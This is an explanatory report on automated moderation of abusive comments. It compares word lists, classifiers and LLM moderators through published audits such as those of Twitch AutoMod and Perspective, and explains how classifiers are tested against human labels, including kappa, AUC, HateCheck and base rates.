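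A site can use both methods. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) describes a 2012 experiment by Sood and colleagues on 6,500 comments from Yahoo Buzz, a news site. A classifier that used word stems and pairs of words did better than word lists, but combining the classifier with a list and a method for spotting near-matches worked best. In *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018), Noever compared 28 features of Wikipedia comments and found that a simple list of bad words was the best predictor of offensiveness. Swear words and slurs are such strong evidence in data like this that a classifier can do well in tests while learning little else.

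### Twitch's AutoMod: a classifier that behaves like a list

Twitch launched its chat filter, AutoMod, in December 2016. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Twitch chat gets nicer with AI-powered moderation* (2016) described it as combining machine learning and natural language processing. AutoMod holds suspect messages for a moderator, and streamers can set how strict it is.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* tested Twitch's AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025 by sending more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through private channels and recording which ones got through. AutoMod's four discrimination filters were generally at their strictest setting.

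| Dataset | Hateful messages flagged (recall) | Acceptable messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC: social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate: messages that people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen: machine-written implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus: tweets | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed more than three quarters of the hateful messages, and over 90 percent of those in the two datasets of implicit hate. On DynaHate it flagged hateful and acceptable messages equally often, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. Stricter settings barely helped; on the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall rose from 5.3 percent at the lowest active setting to 6.4 percent at the highest.

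The researchers suspected that AutoMod was reacting mainly to slurs. To test this, they took 110 offensive posts that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed, and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod then flagged all 110.

The researchers also tested whether AutoMod flags harmless uses of sensitive words, since Twitch's guidelines allow these words in an empowering or affectionate sense. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write harmless sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, including some educational sentences. AutoMod flagged 89.5 percent of the sentences at the "Some Filtering" setting and 98.5 percent at the maximum. The phrases were hand-picked, so these are not false positive rates for ordinary chat, but they suggest that AutoMod takes little account of how someone uses a word.

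The surrounding conversation didn't seem to affect AutoMod's decisions either. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful posts when the researchers sent them on their own, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones.

These results don't prove that AutoMod is a word list, because a trained model could produce them too if it gave slurs very large weights and everything else small ones. Twitch appears to run a separate blocklist, since some messages containing slurs vanished before they reached AutoMod, but outsiders can't see how AutoMod works. The difference hardly matters to a streamer, because AutoMod makes the same mistakes as a word list either way. A site considering a product advertised as machine learning can run the same check by collecting abusive comments that the product misses and seeing whether adding a slur changes the result.

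The 22 percent figure doesn't estimate how much hate AutoMod catches on real streams, because none of the datasets came from Twitch and three of the four consist largely of implicit hate or messages designed to be difficult. Live chat probably contains more open slurs, which AutoMod catches. Better results were possible on these datasets, though, since several language models given Twitch's community guidelines did better than AutoMod on a sample of 10,000 of the messages.

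### Disguised spellings

A word list can catch disguised words by using patterns, normalisation (converting comments to a standard spelling) or edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another). A filter that allows one change will match many misspellings of "idiot", but also "idiom".

A classifier can weigh a near-match to a listed word together with the rest of the comment. This may be why Sood and colleagues got their best results by adding edit distance to a classifier. Models that read character sequences or bytes can learn such resemblances without a separate edit-distance measure.

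PC Gamer's *Twitch's new AutoMod tool uses "machine learning" to create less toxic chat* reported at AutoMod's launch that the tool could detect characters people use to get around filters. The Twitch audit tested this with 50 sensitive phrases and six kinds of alteration that left the meaning clear. AutoMod caught every phrase in its normal spelling, but only 4 percent under some of the alterations. For certain very common slurs, it caught all but one kind of alteration. This may be because Twitch put most of its effort into the worst words, or because its training data contained many variants of them.

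Simple spelling changes have also caused other hate speech classifiers to miss abuse, according to experiments cited in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020).

Normalisation can help a classifier as well as a word list, since it turns an unfamiliar spelling into one that appeared in the training data. But it can also erase real differences between words. A site can reduce this problem by scoring both the original and normalised versions of a comment and sending the comment to a moderator if either score is high. That roughly doubles the computing and adds some false positives. Developers can also add misspelled examples to the training data, which helps mainly with the kinds of misspelling they thought to include.

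### New and coded words

Adding a new insult to a word list is quicker than retraining a classifier to recognize it. But even before either is updated, a classifier may flag a comment containing the insult if the rest of the comment is hostile, because the surrounding words raise the score. If the new word is the only sign of abuse, the classifier will probably miss it.

Classifiers become less accurate as language changes. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) describes a Yahoo classifier trained on roughly 300,000 abusive comments. Its AUC was 90 percent, but its performance declined over time as abusive terms changed. Specialised vocabulary also caused errors.

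Classifiers can miss rare slurs, even old ones. Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier handled common forms of hate speech well, particularly anti-black racism and homophobia, but was less reliable on rarer forms. It misclassified a tweet that called for the deportation of Chinese people and used an old slur for them. That tweet, like every other in the dataset, contained a term from the Hatebase word list. A word list matches a rare slur the same way it matches a common one, but a classifier needs enough examples of a slur to learn a weight for it.

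Slang that belongs to one community has much the same effect as new words. Yang and colleagues think game slang is probably one reason Cleanspeak, Perspective and Detoxify found so little of the abuse in DOTA 2 chat. Another is that the average line was only 2.4 words long, which leaves little context. Software developers have their own vocabulary too. According to *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), word-list detectors can have acceptable precision on developers' discussions, but poor recall when the abuse is subtle or specific to the field.

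A classifier trained on one community can work well in a similar one. A version of ToxBuster trained only on Rainbow Six Siege chat did about as well on For Honor as a version trained on 62,528 lines of For Honor chat. A version trained on news comments did clearly worse. Yang and colleagues conclude that game companies should train on recent game chat instead of general toxicity data. A publisher with several similar games may not need to label much chat for each one.

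Coded words are harder for a list to handle than new slurs, because the code is often an ordinary word and blocking it would also block everyone who uses it in its usual sense. A classifier can in principle use context to tell the two uses apart. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested twelve classifiers and language models on this. It used an LLM to rewrite hateful posts as polite arguments against a group, then made a second version that replaced the group's name with a coded reference. Average recall fell from 43.5 percent on the first version to 32.9 percent on the second.

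Some of that drop reflects how obscure the codes were. People who checked a sample could identify the target in almost all of the first versions but in only 76 percent of the coded ones. One model, Qwen3Guard, flagged more posts after the change, 71 percent compared with 28 percent before. Su and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to coded references. But they tested only hateful posts, so it could also mean that the model flags vague references to groups whether or not they are hostile.

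A site that moderates with an LLM can explain a new code in its policy as soon as a human moderator notices it. It can also give the LLM similar comments that moderators have already ruled on, as Mazzoni and Failla did with past decisions. Either way, a person has to spot the code first, as with a word list.

### Implicit abuse

Unlike a word list, a classifier can learn to catch implicit abuse if its training data contains enough examples. But researchers have often collected that data by searching for slurs and swear words. In the dataset that Davidson and colleagues built this way, only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets lacked a word on Yin and Zubiaga's lists. A model trained on it has almost no examples of hate speech without such words to learn from.

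Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services in *Lost in Moderation* and found that most of them did much worse on implicit hate. They ran their queries between March and August 2024 on two datasets of mostly explicit hate speech, Civil Comments and HateXplain, and two that they class as implicit, SBIC and ToxiGen. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate, in percent.

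| Service | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | SBIC (implicit) | ToxiGen (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92 / 8 | 80 / 44 | 75 / 13 | 48 / 7 |
| Google | 98 / 58 | 96 / 77 | 78 / 50 | 65 / 39 |
| Microsoft | 72 / 20 | 90 / 61 | 58 / 32 | 36 / 16 |
| OpenAI | 74 / 17 | 91 / 41 | 47 / 9 | unclear / 6 |
| Perspective | 79 / 3 | 79 / 42 | 45 / 22 | 25 / 1 |

OpenAI's recall on ToxiGen is unclear because the published figures conflict. The stated error rates give a recall of 67 percent, which would mean an accuracy of about 81 percent on this evenly balanced dataset. But the stated accuracy is 70 percent, which fits a recall of about 46 percent.

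Apart from that uncertain figure, every service had lower recall on both implicit datasets than on either explicit one. Google's service seems the least affected, but its high recall means little because it also flagged between 39 and 77 percent of acceptable posts. Amazon's results on SBIC are more encouraging. It found three quarters of the hateful posts and flagged about one in eight acceptable ones. No word list is likely to do as well on posts with few slurs.

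Perspective missed some of the abuse because of where the threshold was set. On ToxiGen, it flagged only a quarter of the hateful posts and only about 1 percent of the acceptable ones. Its AUC was 83 percent, meaning that it usually scored a hateful post higher than an acceptable one. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more implicit hate, but it would also have produced more false positives.

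### Training on hard examples

Developers can also search for examples their classifier gets wrong. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues hired and trained 20 people to write messages that would fool a hate speech classifier, and called the resulting dataset DynaHate. The researchers trained the first classifier on eleven public datasets totalling about 469,000 entries. The writers saw immediately whether each message had fooled it and adjusted their next attempts. After each round, the researchers added the new messages to the training data and trained another classifier for the writers to try to fool.

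From the second round on, half the entries were altered copies of other entries. The writers changed each one just enough to make a hateful message acceptable, or the reverse. They might negate an attack on a group or redirect it to "the local council". The two versions share most of their words, so a classifier has to learn from the part that changed, because an insult that appears in both can't separate them.

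The first classifier misjudged 54.7 percent of the writers' messages, and the one they faced in the fourth round misjudged 27.7 percent. The drop probably understates the improvement, since the writers were getting better too. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of test cases, rose from 60 to 95 percent, although the writers had practised on some of the same weaknesses in the second round.

The classifier improved much less on implicit hate. It got 40.1 percent of implicit hate wrong in the second round and 44.5 percent in the fourth, compared with 18.3 percent of threats in the fourth. Two more rounds of training brought no visible gain against writers who were also improving.

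The method is expensive, since the writers worked for four months at £16 an hour and experts had to review disputed entries. The method can also teach a classifier the habits of the people who wrote the examples. Vidgen and colleagues found that performance dropped substantially when they tested a model on messages by writers whose work was not in its training data. They therefore used such writers for about half of each test set and banned stock sentences in which only the name of the group changed. Small sites can't run a project like this, but they can use the published dataset or add their own moderators' corrections to a classifier's training data.

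### LLM moderators

LLM moderators usually find more implicit abuse than older classifiers do. *SoftHateBench* is a demanding test because its posts contain no open attack. A post might argue that a town should protect itself from crime and add that a certain group brings crime, leaving readers to conclude that the group should be expelled. The hardest versions also hide hostility behind disclaimers and insinuation. The table shows the percentage of hateful posts that each type of system caught.

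| | Original hateful posts | Polite arguments | With coded group names | With veiled hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifiers (average of 3) | 57 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Guard models (average of 3) | 70 | 35 | 38 | 18 |
| Open-weight LLMs (average of 4) | 91 | 65 | 45 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83 | 36 | 18 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 70 | 49 | 50 |

GPT-5 mini caught half of the veiled posts, while the older classifiers caught 7 percent. But when three trained annotators checked a sample, a majority accepted only 64 percent of the veiled posts as hateful, compared with 85 percent of the polite arguments. A system that always agreed with the majority would therefore have scored about 64 percent in the last column.

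Su and colleagues argue that the models fail because they don't connect a post's statements to its conclusion. When they supplied the missing step, one small model's recall on the veiled posts rose from 23 to 92 percent. But the missing step was often a plainly hostile claim, such as that the group harms the community. The model may have reacted only to that claim, which weakens the evidence for their explanation.

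It's also debatable whether a site should remove such posts. Su and colleagues say the posts appear to comply with typical policies, and the models did worst on topics such as politics, where hostility can resemble legitimate debate. A site that bans only open attacks may not count the missed posts as errors. The main test also contained only hateful posts, so a model could have scored 100 percent by flagging everything.

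*ToxiTwitch* (2026) tested two LLMs, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model, on chat from two Twitch channels, with messages labelled as toxic or acceptable. The models caught 81 to 90 percent of the toxic messages, but only 25 to 37 percent of the messages they flagged were toxic. The study attributes the false positives to the models' lack of information about each channel's norms. A moderator reviewing these flags would have seen mostly harmless messages, whereas AutoMod's main fault in the audit was missing hateful ones.

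Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. They tested GPT-5.1 on tweets in eight languages, representative of a full day on Twitter. It achieved high recall only with very low precision, and conventional classifiers had a similar trade-off. Those classifiers often mistook swearing for hate speech and, much as a word list would, flagged people who were quoting hate speech. Newer LLMs have since replaced the ones in all these tests and may do better.

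LLM moderators can also reach different decisions about the same post. *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026), which Dominican Republic Post republished from Al Jazeera, describes a University of Pennsylvania comparison of seven AI moderation systems. Mistral's moderation service scored many examples close to the maximum, while OpenAI's often gave much lower scores, sometimes less than half those of other systems. A site that switches providers may therefore remove different comments even if its rules stay the same.

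## How are classifiers tested against human labels?

To test a classifier, researchers have people label a set of comments and count how often the classifier's flags match the labels. The result can mislead if the labels are unreliable, or because a good overall figure can hide frequent errors on one kind of comment.

### Making a reference label

A reference label is the judgment that researchers count as correct when they test a classifier. To produce these labels, they write instructions, show each comment to several raters and combine the raters' answers, usually by majority vote.

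Raters of the Civil Comments dataset could label a comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, count a comment as toxic if at least half its raters chose one of the first two labels. About two thirds of the comments they used had four raters, and an even split among them counts as toxic. Under a "more than half" rule, it would count as acceptable.

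Small panels also make mistakes by chance. If one reader in five would find a comment toxic, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will still call it toxic about 10 percent of the time. With eleven raters, the figure is about 1 percent. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that panel sizes vary widely in Jigsaw's data, with as few as 3 raters for some comments and 4,936 for one. A comment that one of three raters calls toxic gets a toxicity of 33 percent, while one that 100 of 1,000 raters call toxic gets 10 percent, even though the first figure rests on one person's opinion.

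### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually check reference labels by measuring how well the raters agree. The simplest measure is the share of comments on which two raters give the same answer, but this is high whenever abuse is rare. If two raters each flag 100 of 1,000 comments, and only 50 of these are the same, they still agree on 90% of all the comments.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater allows | Total |
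|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First rater allows | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two labelers agree on 900 of the 1,000 comments, or 90 percent, but of the 100 comments each one flags, the other flags only 50. Two people who each flagged 10 percent of comments at random would both flag about 1 percent and both allow about 81 percent, so they would agree on about 82 percent by chance.

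Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the raters had each flagged 500 comments and still agreed on 90 percent, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

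In moderation data, raters often have high agreement but a modest kappa. For *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two people checked 100 Reddit comments for personal attacks and agreed on 96, but their kappa was 0.69. Those figures imply that each person flagged only about seven comments, so four disagreements were a lot relative to the number flagged.

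Kappa can also compare a classifier with the reference labels, with the classifier taking the place of one rater.

### Strict and open-ended instructions

Much of the disagreement between raters comes from the question they are asked. For *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

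| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not help. Raters who were given it seem to have fallen back on their own opinions, since both groups had low agreement and the tweets that divided one did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. Perspective's raters also worked from a short definition, about one sentence long, so they probably did not agree closely on difficult comments.

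Röttger and colleagues argue that whoever commissions labels should decide in advance how the labels will be used. Open-ended questions suit a survey of what people find hateful, where disagreement is part of the result. A platform that wants to enforce its own policy needs strict guidelines. Disagreement then means that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear, and both problems are fixable.

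Raters need training and time to consult strict guidelines, and no guidelines cover every case. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. High agreement among raters also shows only that they applied the rules consistently. If the policy wrongly treats a phrase as abuse, well-trained raters will all label it as abuse, and a classifier that copies their labels will get a high score.

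### Showing raters the preceding comment

Raters usually see a comment without the discussion its readers saw. "Keep the hell out" looks hostile unless the rater knows that it answers the question "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" Context can also make a comment look worse. "Great argument!" is friendly by itself but probably sarcastic after a comment that called someone "inherently stupid".

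Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had five new raters judge each of 10,000 Civil Comments posts together with the preceding comment. They compared the results with the original ratings, which were made without that comment. The share of raters who found the post toxic fell for 24.3 percent of posts and rose for 9.6 percent. Some of these changes are due only to the different panel sizes. One toxic vote is 25 percent of a panel of four but 20 percent of a panel of five, so the share would fall even if the context made no difference.

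The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7 percent of posts, but most of those were acceptable with or without context, so the high figure doesn't show that context hardly matters. In Yue and Vance's analysis of nearly all the same posts, the original raters had called 7.2 percent toxic, while the raters who saw the preceding comment called only 1.2 percent toxic. At least five in six of the posts first labelled toxic therefore lost that label. The second group were different people, working some years later, so context may not explain all of the drop.

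An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020), found the opposite net effect. The researchers showed 250 Wikipedia comments to two separate groups, one with the preceding comment and one without. Nine comments became toxic with context and four stopped being toxic. In a larger sample, raters called 1.5 percent of comments toxic with context and 0.6 percent without, although the two groups judged different comments. Xenos and colleagues nevertheless describe their own result as consistent with this one. Wikipedia editors and newspaper readers may argue differently, and neither study establishes whether context generally raises or lowers toxicity ratings.

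In preliminary trials by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, raters also tended to ignore the context when shown more of the thread. The team then showed only the discussion's title and the preceding comment, and made raters read that comment by asking whether it was more or less toxic than the one being rated. Context can also mislead raters. For *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), the same people labelled tweets twice, three months apart, first without the earlier tweets and then with them. The researchers judged that the context had led raters to the wrong answer in about 10 percent of the cases they examined, and that in another 14 percent the tweet was so unclear that the answer was arbitrary.

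When raters label a test set without seeing the surrounding conversation, a classifier that takes the conversation into account scores no better for doing so, and may score worse. Some newer datasets avoid this problem. Raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), for example, saw each Reddit comment much as it had appeared on the site.

### ROC AUC

Kappa, precision and recall all depend on the threshold. To judge the scores without setting a threshold, researchers use AUC (in full, ROC AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen abusive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one.

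Suppose a classifier gives three abusive comments scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four acceptable ones scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair an abusive comment with an acceptable one. The abusive comment scores higher in ten of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or 83 percent. A tie would count as half. AUC is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. That area equals the chance that a randomly chosen abusive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one.

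AUC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same if every score is halved. It therefore can't show whether a site has chosen a sensible threshold. This is why Perspective could rank ToxiGen's posts fairly well and still miss most of the hateful ones. AUC also stays the same when abuse becomes rarer, although precision falls.

### When the majority is not the whole answer

A majority vote leaves the raters who disagreed out of the test, and disagreement is common. In the survey for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants disagreed in some way on 85 percent of comments. Experienced moderators also disagree. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which moderators of a popular Reddit community disagreed on 29 percent of removed posts. The result also depends on who the raters are. *ModelCitizens*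 (2025) found that members of a targeted group and outsiders often judge the same text differently.

Gordon and colleagues asked how well a classifier would do if its decisions were compared with each rater's own opinion. They first had to separate real disagreement from carelessness, because people sometimes contradict themselves. To do this, they used about 100,000 cases in Jigsaw's Civil Comments data in which a rater had labelled the same comment again. On comments that between 55 and 60 percent of raters called toxic, raters changed their answer in 29 percent of cases. If each person has a usual answer and departs from it at random, about 18 percent of the labels on such comments were slips.

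The researchers used these rates to estimate how many raters really held each view. For a comment with six toxic votes and four non-toxic ones, they estimated that 54 percent of the labels were settled opinions that the comment was toxic, 28 percent were settled opinions that it was not, and 18 percent were slips, which they discarded. They then scored the classifier against the settled opinions.

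| | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real classifier, against majority labels | 97% | 53% | 83% |
| Real classifier, against individual opinions | 73% | 51% | 50% |
| Perfect predictor of the majority, against individual opinions | 73% | 77% | 49% |

The last row gives the results for an imaginary classifier that always matches the majority. Even this classifier finds only half of what individual people consider toxic. In an invented example, ten people read each of 100 comments. Eight comments get eight toxic votes each, 64 get one each, and the rest get none. A classifier that matches the majority flags only the first eight comments. These received 64 of the 128 toxic votes, so the classifier's recall measured against individuals is 50 percent.

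The same method hardly changed the results for less contentious tasks. A classifier that always agreed with the majority of labelers still scored 99.7 percent at deciding which sense of a word a sentence used, and 91 percent at naming the object in a small picture.

The true ceiling on AUC for toxicity is probably somewhat higher than 73 percent, though still far below 97. A second way of estimating the slips put the perfect predictor's AUC at 81 percent instead of 73. The researchers also checked their method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, so that their usual answers were known. The correction closed only about a third of the gap in AUC between the raw labels and those usual answers.

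How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A platform has to keep or remove each comment, so no classifier can satisfy people who disagree about what should happen to it. If the platform has chosen to follow the majority or a written policy, agreement with labels made on that basis is the right measure of whether the software works. The adjusted figures instead measure how many people will think its decisions are wrong. They also suggest that a better model alone won't reduce those objections much, since the real classifier's AUC was already almost as high as the perfect one's. Letting readers choose their own thresholds might help more.

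### HateCheck

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which comments a classifier gets wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses functional testing, a method from software engineering that checks one ability at a time. It has 29 tests with 3,728 short English test cases. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hateful statements, such as threats, slurs or disguised spellings. The other eleven contain acceptable statements that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", for comparison with "I hate immigrants".

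The researchers chose the tests by reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote most cases as templates and filled in the names of seven groups, so that each group appears equally often. Five trained people then checked every case. The researchers dropped any case on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with everything made from the same template. They also left out humour, because the people they interviewed disagreed about when a joke is hateful. Because HateCheck tests only clear cases, a classifier's errors on it are hard to attribute to disagreement over the labels.

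In a December 2020 evaluation, Perspective classified 76.6 percent of cases correctly overall, using its identity attack score and a threshold of 0.5. Its accuracy varied widely between individual tests.

| Kind of statement | Correct label | Perspective was right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 100% |
| Hate expressed with swearing | Hateful | 100% |
| Swearing without hate | Acceptable | 98% |
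| Hate with digits in place of letters | Hateful | 68% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66% |
| Reclaimed slur | Acceptable | 28% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | Acceptable | 18% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | Acceptable | 16% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Acceptable | 4% |

Perspective evidently distinguished hateful swearing from harmless swearing, but it made many more errors when the rest of a sentence rejected a hateful phrase. A developer who knows this can add examples of negation and counterspeech to the training data. The developer could not tell from the 76.6 percent figure alone what to change.

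Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. About 69 percent of HateCheck's cases are hateful, and Perspective was right on 89.5 percent of those and 48.2 percent of the acceptable ones. If the proportions were reversed, Perspective's overall accuracy would be 61 percent. SiftNinja, a commercial rival, caught only 9 percent of the hateful cases and scored 33 percent overall. With the proportions reversed, it would score 62 percent and narrowly beat Perspective.

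A good result on HateCheck is weaker evidence than a bad one. Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness. The cases were written for HateCheck, average nine words and have no surrounding conversation, so the percentages don't estimate error rates on a real site. For example, people in a given forum may seldom write sentences like the test case "No Muslim deserves to die". HateCheck is best used alongside a labelled sample of the site's own comments.

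*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, since most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

### An error that good agreement can hide

A test suite can only reveal weaknesses that its designers thought to test for, and few people would have thought to test the word "you". Yue and Vance compared the answers of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with human labels on news comments (1.25 million for Haiku). They asked the models the same four-way question that the original raters had answered. They then counted second-person words, such as "you" and "your", in only the comments that the raters considered acceptable.

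| Share of acceptable comments flagged | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 52% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
| A single human rater | 6% | 10% |

The single rater is picked at random from each comment's own raters and judged against the majority of the others. This gives a fair idea of how often one person disagrees with the group. Human false positives rose by about two thirds as the word "you" became more frequent, while Haiku's more than quadrupled. Detoxify's tripled, but from such a low level that few comments were affected.

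People who say "you" a lot might also be ruder, so the researchers changed only the pronouns in clearly acceptable replies at least two levels down in a thread. Replacing "you" with "they" cut the share that Haiku flagged as toxic from 28 to 20 percent. In a separate set of replies, replacing "they" with "you" raised it from 10 to 15 percent. The pronoun itself therefore causes many of the flags. For example, Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they".

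The models may have flagged some insults that the raters missed, but this probably doesn't explain most of the pattern. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, for example, though many moderators would remove it. But among comments that received no votes for toxicity or for a subtype such as insult, Haiku still flagged 8 percent of those without "you" and 43 percent of those with four or more uses of the word.

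Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic did not help, and neither did showing it the preceding comment. The five other language models in the study also flagged comments containing "you" too often. When the researchers used Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia comments and asked about each dataset's own kind of abuse, Haiku flagged acceptable comments containing "you" 3 to 8 percentage points more often than other acceptable comments, compared with 17 points on news comments.

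This bias can produce a false finding about how people behave. Replies deeper in a thread are more likely to address someone. Among acceptable comments, 23 percent of those that start a thread contain "you" or a similar word, compared with 61 percent of those at least six replies down. Discussions seem to get nastier as they go on when Haiku labels the comments, because the share labeled toxic rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, but in the human labels that share falls by 0.12 points per level.

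Overall agreement can't reveal such an error because it depends only on how many mistakes a classifier makes. For example, two classifiers tested on 1,000 comments, 100 of them abusive, might each find 70 of the abusive comments and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 acceptable ones. The first might spread its wrongful flags evenly across the acceptable comments, while all of the second's fall among the 300 that address someone.

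| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| Precision | 61% | 61% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| False positive rate, comments that address someone | 5% | 15% |
| False positive rate, other comments | 5% | 0% |

The two classifiers differ only in the last two rows. On a forum where members mostly talk to each other, the second would be far more annoying. Yue and Vance prove that even a model with a kappa of 0.9, far higher than any in their study, could produce an estimate that toxicity falls by 1.30 points per level or rises by 1.65. Choosing a prompt by its kappa can also make the estimate worse. When they added eight labelled examples to Haiku's prompt, kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.27, but the false rise in toxicity got larger.

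A tester can look for such errors by calculating the false positive rate separately for different kinds of acceptable comment, such as long and short ones, or replies and opening posts, but someone still has to guess which differences matter. Researchers who only need one reliable statistic can instead have people label a random sample and use it to correct the classifier's result. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) does this for findings based on Perspective, using 10,000 human labels. Yue and Vance choose the sample more selectively, and about 1,000 labels were enough to rule out the rise found using Haiku.

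### When the classifier changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version of the classifier tested. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users, and warned that it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts.

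They began with RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset behind the 49 percent fall that Hartmann and colleagues describe. Its creators had scored about 100,000 sentences from the web with Perspective by September 2020 and split each one into an opening, which a language model is asked to continue, and the rest. In February 2023, 11,676 openings scored above 0.5, down from 21,744. These counts amount to a 46 percent fall, although the paper also gives the figure as 49 percent. Of the 25,000 whole sentences the creators had chosen with scores of at least 0.75, only 5,228 still scored that high.

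The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models by how often Perspective scored their output as toxic. It kept each model's original score, so models added at different times had been scored by different versions of Perspective. HELM had been running for less than six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved output. The results changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, including an OpenAI model that moved from 35th place to 23rd.

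Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. Researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and used Perspective to score only their own method. Because newer versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, a new method could look better than it was. One method's score fell from 33 to 24 percent when it was rescored only months after publication.

The study did not compare either version of Perspective with human labels, so it does not show that the newer one was less accurate. Jigsaw may have been correcting mistakes. Pozzobon and colleagues object that nobody could tell whether scores had changed because the texts were different or because Perspective was. They recommend that researchers record the date of every score, rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones, and keep a fixed control set to rescore whenever they add a model.

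A website's moderators can take the same precaution by rescoring the same few hundred labelled comments every month, so that they notice when an update has made their old threshold too strict or too lenient. Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible once the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare other classifiers with it.

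## How accurate are classifiers when abuse is rare?

When abuse is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if it seldom flags an acceptable comment. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments, 1 percent of them abusive, and its classifier has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. The classifier flags 9,000 of the 10,000 abusive comments and 49,500 of the 990,000 acceptable ones. Only 9,000 of its 58,500 flags are correct, a precision of 15 percent. On a test set split evenly between abusive and acceptable comments, the same classifier would have a precision of 95 percent.

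| Share of comments that are abusive | Abusive comments flagged, per million | Acceptable comments flagged, per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |

In general, if a share t of comments is abusive,

odds that a flagged comment is abusive = (recall / false positive rate) × t/(1 − t)

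The first factor depends on the classifier and the second on the site. In the example, the odds are 18 × 1/99, or 2 to 11. To reach 90 percent precision on this site with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 1,000 of the 990,000 acceptable comments, a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent.

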